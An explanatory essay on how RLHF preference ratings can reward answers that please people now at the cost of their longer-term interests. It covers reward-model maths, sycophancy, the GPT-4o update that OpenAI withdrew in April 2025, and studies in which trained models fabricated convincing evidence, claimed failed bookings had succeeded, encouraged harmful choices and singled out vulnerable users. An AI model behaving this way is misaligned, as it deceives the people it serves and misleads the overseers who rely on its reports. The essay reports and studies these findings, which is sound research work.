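# In-the-moment ratings and people's long-term and reflective interests

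## What a preference rating records, and what it can miss

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human judgments of their answers. A person reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, or presses a thumbs-up button under a single reply. Developers collect many of these judgments and train the assistant to produce more of what people favoured, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

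Most of these judgments are immediate ratings, which people give just after reading an answer and before anyone has acted on it. Critics argue that such ratings favor answers that please, sound confident or keep people coming back, sometimes at the expense of what would serve people better. This criticism mixes two standards. A person's long-term interest depends on how an interaction affects their life later. Their reflective interest is what they would want after getting the facts and thinking them through. The two often agree, but someone may think hard and still choose a comforting answer that leaves them worse off, or choose thoughtlessly and benefit by luck.

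### From a comparison to a training signal

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference feedback and use it to fit a reward model, a second model that scores new answers as people would. Finally, they use the reward model to score the first model's answers and adjust the first model to produce answers that score higher.

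Suppose a user pastes in a grant application and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A calls it compelling and tidies two sentences. Answer B points out that the budget exceeds the funder's limit. A rater, the person who judges answers for training, reads both and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training, which leaves out the rater's reasons. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

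The usual way to turn wins and losses into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same constant to both changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In this model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer over the second. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer A, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

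The assistant then trains against these scores, with a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It keeps the assistant near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the assistant from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible solution has a simple form:

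new chance of an answer = original chance × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when two answers are compared, so the new odds are the original odds times exp(gap / β). If β is 0.1, an illustrative value, and A and B were equally likely at the start, the new odds are exp(ln(1.5) / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. When choosing between these two answers, the assistant would flatter the applicant about 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the warning.

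The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same 60–40 split as among the raters. With β = 0.1, even a 51–49 lean among raters becomes roughly 60–40 in the assistant. The result also depends on the original model's probabilities. If the original model gave an answer once in 10,000 times and a single rival the rest of the time, that answer would still appear less than once in 100 times after the same fifty-eightfold boost.

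This describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same optimum and test its direction by experiment. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the sycophantic answers received the higher average reward. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased the share of sycophantic answers on these prompts and reduced it on the rest. Optimisation thus amplified the reward model's existing bias, which on most prompts favoured correction. Commercial developers'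 own reward models may have different biases.

Even if most raters prefer flattery, training may not increase it, because the size of the majority also matters. Shapira and colleagues show that under gentle optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten pairs, each of those pairs contributes +0.41. If the flattery in the tenth is so excessive that 99% reject it, that pair contributes −4.6. The average is then just below zero, so training would slightly reduce agreement. Harder optimisation can reverse this, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores come to dominate.

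### Who judges what, and when

"Human feedback" covers several kinds of evidence. Paid raters usually work through data vendors and follow long written instructions. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Chat products also collect judgments from their users through thumbs buttons and by occasionally asking them to compare two answers side by side. Developers also run A/B tests, giving two groups of users different versions of a product and comparing what the groups do.

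| Signal | Who judges | What they judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A rater under instructions | Two or more answers, often to somebody else's question | Right after reading |
| User's side-by-side choice | The person who asked | Two answers to their own question | During the conversation |
| Thumbs up or down | Those users who care to press | One answer, with no rival in view | Usually during the conversation |
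| A/B test | Nobody directly; the developer compares behaviour | Two versions of the product | Over the length of the test |

Lambert says that whether a company trains on its users' choices or only uses them to compare models depends on the product. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. An A/B test can pick up things that happen after a conversation has ended, which the other signals in the table rarely do, but it typically measures engagement, such as clicks, replies and return visits. Someone may return to an assistant because it helped, because it partly helped, or out of habit. Lambert similarly worries that developers can interpret closed tabs and repeated questions as preferences without asking how the measurement interacts with the setting.

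In paid comparisons, the rater is often not the user. A stranger judging the two replies to the grant applicant has no stake in the grant and may never have seen the funder's rules. According to Lambert, it is also unsettled whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labelling many answers in a row shifts their preferences.

Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with inspiring the suggestion that the person who writes a prompt should perhaps not label the answers, to avoid sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will tend to favour the answer that confirms it, and that the prompt's author is the person most likely to share it. If the roles are separated, however, the rater knows less about the asker's circumstances, and long conversations become impractical to collect,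 because somebody has to choose an answer on the spot before the next turn can begin.

### Facts, consequences and reflection

The grant application shows three ways in which a rating can go astray.

The rater may lack facts. A rater who does not know the funder's limit cannot tell whether answer B has found a fatal error or invented one, and a confident compliment is easier to believe than a warning that takes ten minutes to check. The rater may also lack facts about the user, such as that this is their third attempt and the deadline is tonight, or about the AI system itself.

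A rating can also miss consequences that have not happened yet, such as a rejection letter that may arrive months later. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that standard preference models assume people judge only what happens in the behaviour they are shown. Their example is a car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long one well inland. A person who has just watched the car take the cliff road safely may prefer that route, expecting the trained system to drive equally well. If the trained system drives slightly worse, following that preference could send the car off the cliff.

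Dandekar and colleagues primed people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities and found a statistically significant shift in their preferences. This suggests that people look ahead when they judge, so an immediate rating already contains a forecast. But the forecast is only as accurate as the rater's beliefs, and in ordinary preference collection nobody corrects it once the outcome is known.

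Suppose an applicant knows that their budget is over the limit and expects to be rejected, but still gives the higher rating to a response that compliments the application, because it is late and the compliment is nice. The applicant has all the relevant facts and has predicted the outcome correctly. Yet if asked the next morning what kind of help they want from an assistant, they might say they would rather hear about the budget. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the economist Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy flattery and wish they didn't. The paper observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not reflect this view, and that it treats preferences as stable even though they change as people have new experiences.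 Some philosophers go further and identify a person's good with what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and rational.

These failures need different fixes. A rater who is knowledgeable or has time to look things up can supply the funder's limit, and waiting reveals the outcome. Neither ensures that the applicant has considered which answers they want to get. An applicant who does consider this may prefer the compliment, and it would then be odd to call the rating mistaken by the reflective standard, even if the application does badly.

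### The charge of myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. Alignment here means training an AI system to behave as people intend and value. They argue that current methods rest on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them and society over time.

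Denton and colleagues draw part of their argument from a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They cite it when they describe preferences as changeable, conflicted, dependent on context and often biased towards immediate satisfaction, and when they discuss RLHF's reliance on real-time judgments of individual responses. They add an account of what might go wrong over months and years of use, in people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. For example, they report a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. A user who felt helped each day would have had no reason to give a negative rating.

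Denton and colleagues claim only that training for satisfaction in the moment can enable the harms they describe or make them worse. They write that the behaviours current alignment methods encourage are "not the exclusive drivers" of those harms. They also concede that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours, since AI is only one of many influences on people's lives.

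That caveat limits what the cancer study can support. A specialist might lose skill by leaning on any tool that does part of the job well, even one trained without human ratings. Such evidence shows that satisfaction now and loss later can occur together. Showing that immediate ratings caused the loss would require comparing assistants trained differently, but the literature that Denton and colleagues assemble mostly concerns the effects of using AI in general.

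They also acknowledge that the alternative raises a problem of paternalism. If developers stop deferring to what users prefer in the moment, somebody has to decide whose welfare counts, over what period and by which values, and standards of well-being differ between cultures. They propose treating immediate and long-term benefit as objectives to balance, without replacing users' present preferences with one fixed idea of their good.

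Human ratings are only part of present-day training. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check. Since Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI in 2022, they have also used AI feedback, in which a model judges answers, sometimes against a list of written principles. Lambert estimates that one such judgment costs less than a cent. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of supervision, since explicit rules need not reproduce raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

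Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias, so it can introduce systematic errors into the trained model. Denton and colleagues add that methods based on written principles still generally assess isolated outputs. An AI judge given the funder's rules can close the factual gap in the grant example, but like a human rater, it gives its rating before anyone has sent the application.

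AI developers also still use human feedback. Some research finds that sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to models works best. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact balance between human and AI judgments in their latest models is not public.

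## Answers that convince raters without being right

When anyone can check the answer to a question given enough time, researchers can cleanly test immediate ratings by comparing what raters approved with what was true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such a test on language models before and after RLHF. Other researchers have since challenged their numbers.

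The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages several thousand words long. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. A rater then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The model wrote a program, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could write and run test cases.

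For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and no rater knew which version of the model had produced an answer. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The programs were checked against an average of 34 tests per problem.

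After RLHF, raters approved more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model trained on human verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
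| Reading; reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters who saw the trained model's arguments were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Lower effort does not explain the change, since reading raters used their full three minutes for both versions, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

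### Why the gap grew

Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests because programming raters in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated human judgment well, including its weaknesses, but didn't measure correctness, since a program that passed the easy tests and failed the hard ones received the full reward.

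The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that raters wrote. They contained fewer of the crashes that raters looked for first, and they were harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet only the latter failed the rater's first test. In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the argument sometimes switched sides halfway through. After training, the model argued consistently and invented plausible statistics, so raters lost the clues that had helped them catch mistakes.

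The analysis by Shapira and colleagues explains this more generally, because their main theorem covers any trait an answer can have, including "wrong but convincing". In the ideal optimum of RLHF,

new share − old share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the original model's answers with the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) among those answers, m₀ is the same average among the rest, and Z is the normalising constant. If convincing errors score higher than the alternatives, training produces more of them. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the original model's answers have the trait and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement with users' mistakes from growing. It subtracts β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. To apply it, the developer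 must know which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than it had with the imperfect reward, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the larger increase.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and were more critical. They argue that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings, because they made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score should measure. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. The run with the answer key cannot show who is right, because it replaced the disputed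 rewards and so could not reveal a fault in them. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence for it, so the sizes in the table are unreliable.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a test set of marketplace conversations, the model also used all four tracked kinds of misleading language more often, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, ranging from about 4% for unverified claims to 9.8% for weasel words.

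### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparison data on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was one of the most predictive features. They were also more likely to prefer a truthful answer. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

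Sharma and colleagues then compared answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no reasons, so this figure overstates the preference for agreement. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

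When Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

Recent work suggests that human raters play a more limited role in this problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is good service. They used an AI grader to score how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less validating answer from the share in which raters preferred the more validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the most common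 result was that both answers were equally validating, and the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

One exception was invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's bad justification for how they had treated somebody, where the gap in Chatbot Arena reached 23.4 points. It was 3.4 in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowd-workers were asked to imagine they had written the requests. The pattern fits the conjecture that people go easier on answers to their own prompts, but it does not test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and models.

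Preference training does not always increase sycophantic agreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared models that share the same base weights. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from Meta's Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, which differ only in their later training, but rose 3.6 times from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, a version that other developers tuned on preferences.

### Length, confidence and public votes

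Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. In one 2023 experiment, a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer and worse answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers and a slight one for a warmer tone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the criteria that mattered for safety.

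Part of the bias may come from the AI models used in place of human raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, disagreed with the human choice between two long answers. In 248 of them, GPT-4o picked the longer answer while people preferred the concise one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a case where reward models preferred a vague survey of a topic and most people preferred specific technical detail. Replacing human raters with AI judges could strengthen the bias towards length.

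Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows what happens when such preferences decide a public ranking. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction for style, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B))

The coefficient γ accounts for the votes that style can explain, and r ranks the models on what remains. But an answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case the formula also removes some of its merit. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's voting site, describes the same difficulty. It notes that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win against others of similar quality, and that on open-ended questions this is hard to separate from genuine preference.

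In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which placed it second. But voters had judged an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole drop. Voters who enjoyed the chattier answers had not necessarily made a mistake.

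### What better-equipped raters could fix

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment wanted the right answer and were paid more for finding it. A rater who accepted a fabricated statistic in the third minute was failing by their own standard at that moment, whether or not they later changed their mind. The answer key for the reading task also came from people, but they had as long as they needed. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers likewise had no internet access or fact-checking tools. In both experiments, the obvious remedy is to give raters more time, expertise or help, such as an AI system that points out possible errors.

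Giving raters more time may not be enough. The reward model in the first row of the table was trained on ratings made without a time limit, yet training with it raised the rate of accepted errors as much as training with Chatbot Arena votes did. If the bugs do not explain this, a likely reason is that a reward model copies its raters' judgments imperfectly, and training favors the answers it overrates. Checking also takes more effort as tasks get harder. When nobody can check an answer in advance, researchers can wait for the outcome or simulate it, as in *RLHS* (2025).

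Some ratings may not record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding a settled view, especially about values. Better facts would not reveal a preference in raters who have none. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

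The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are the most likely example here of a real conflict between what people want now and what they want later. A voter may pick the answer that takes their side because it feels good, then wish a week later that they had heard the other side. But they may also sincerely believe they were in the right, in which case the vote would be another mistake from lack of information. Telling these cases apart would require voters who know their claim is weak, prefer the supportive answer anyway, and say afterwards whether they stand by the choice. The votes don't record what voters knew about their claim or whether they later stood by their choice.

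### Whether response times help

Developers could also record how long raters take. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and decides when the total reaches a threshold. If v is how much more the person values answer A than answer B, and b is the threshold, then

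P(A chosen) = σ(2bv)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again. From choices alone we can estimate only the product of b and v, but how long people take to choose adds information, because people with strong preferences reach the threshold sooner.

When raters disagree, the option that wins the most votes may not be the one they prefer on average. Suppose b is 1, nine raters in ten slightly prefer A (v = 0.2), and the tenth strongly prefers B (v = −3). A wins about 54% of the votes, although the average v is −0.12, which favours B. The tenth rater takes about a third as long to decide as the others. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by its speed recovers the true average of v as the data grow, even if each anonymous rater answers only once.

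They tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Their method scored about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match with the direction of the group's average preference, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain is small, and nobody in the study judged AI answers. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious. With AI answers, response times would also depend on length, since longer answers take longer to read. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, though *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes also recording how raters read.

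So the time a rater takes can indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. It is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, since a rater fully convinced by a false argument may decide quickly. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters averaged 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the untrained model's, a difference of 3%, while their error rate rose by almost half. Speed also can't show whether people would stand by their preference later. In the money experiment, someone who quickly takes the smaller sum today counts as strongly preferring it, whether or not they regret it when the larger payment would have arrived.

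## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its thumbs-up signal

Wen and colleagues could count their raters' mistakes because they had an answer key, but a company that trains a general-purpose assistant partly on its users' approval has no such key for most conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

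### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By OpenAI's description, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

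OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff went back only as far as a late-March version, known internally as GG, because they wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

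### How one more reward could tip the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory (stored information about the user) and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

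A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer combines two signals with a weight w:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 1 lower on the thumbs signal, and the combined score gives the thumbs signal a weight of w and the main signal a weight of 1 − w. The honest answer leads by 0.4 if w is 0, and by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 if w is 0.2. If a separate change to memory reduces the lead by 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.2 with the memory change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.08 with both changes.

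At the ideal optimum of RLHF, with β = 0.1 and two answers that started out equally likely, the model gives the honest answer about 98% of the time before any change, 77% with the thumbs signal alone, 88% with the memory change alone and 31% with both. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see a model that was usually honest. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, but it also evaluates the combined model. These numbers are only illustrative, since OpenAI published neither the weights on its reward signals nor a description of its main signal.

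The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is thin. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to test its effect. The posts also differ on how new the signal was. OpenAI first described thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping its models, then three days later as an additional reward introduced in this update. Both could be true if earlier models used the data differently, but OpenAI did not explain. The diagnosis inside the company was blunter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

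### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the release, and only one of them gave a warning.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best-scoring candidates |
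| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Slightly "off", according to some testers |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users liked it and came back more often |

None of these checks tested for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

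The A/B test could not make up for the missing check because it measured the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattering model will then do better in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. Return visits have the same weakness if people come back because they enjoy being praised.

OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel specifically to discuss the new version's sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave favourable numbers more weight than a subjective objection, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

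OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. It said it would revise its use of feedback to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily, but did not promise to stop training on thumbs data. The revision lengthens the period over which users judge the product, but satisfaction after a month is still a rating and may not match a user's long-term or reflective interest.

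### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains mainly on thumbs ratings. These ratings do not come in pairs, so the usual comparison method does not apply. The researchers instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each conversation. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations with especially high ratings and away from those with especially low ones.

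They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used language models to play the users. The conversations covered four situations:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rated the model highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
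- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Similar ones appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

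Users rated the bookings without key information, and would not have pressed thumbs-up if they had seen the failed tool call. In the therapy chats, the user can see the whole reply, and the harm comes from acting on it later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was the least realistic. Simulated users who took the harmful action always had a pleasant experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more generously, so the model got higher ratings by persuading them to take it.

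In a further experiment on therapy chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to tell the groups apart from their background descriptions and encouraged harm only among the 2%, because this earned the highest total reward. This risk is greater with users than with paid raters. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only use tactics that work on average, but it can use a user's history or a memory of earlier chats to adapt to that user.

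Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it improved the benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was.

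Screening the training data worked better. Before each round of training, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations it judged harmful. They tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the screening model to detect. In the therapy chats, the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed the screening.

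The study's main limit is that all of its user feedback was simulated. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the targeting result would matter even if only a small minority of real users behaved like the simulated ones, but the simulation cannot show how large that minority is or how much its ratings would affect a commercial model. OpenAI also did not train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, as this experiment largely did. Its main reward signal still had some influence, which may explain why GPT-4o became more flattering to users in general rather than developing the behaviours Williams and colleagues saw.

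### Later tests of the cause

If thumbs and similar ratings were the main source of sycophancy, preference training should make models much more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three families of open models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. Their three tests measured whether models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

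After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the larger increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers for passing automatic checks, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. So removing human ratings from training would not remove sycophancy.

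This does not rule out that the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The open models learned from prepared datasets, while the April update used live reactions from ChatGPT users. The models may also have differed in sycophancy before fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in base models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. OpenAI's claim is also narrower than the one Yang and colleagues reject. OpenAI said a new signal made an existing tendency worse, which could be true even if most of the tendency came from elsewhere.

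The company's tentative remark that memory can add to the problem in some cases has better support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without information about the user. A matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Personal context can therefore increase agreement without further training on anyone's approval.

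The same researchers found that Chatbot Arena voters' lean towards the more validating answer grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high. Among Anthropic's crowd-workers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This contrast fits the conjecture that people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, but it is not a test of it.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

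For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

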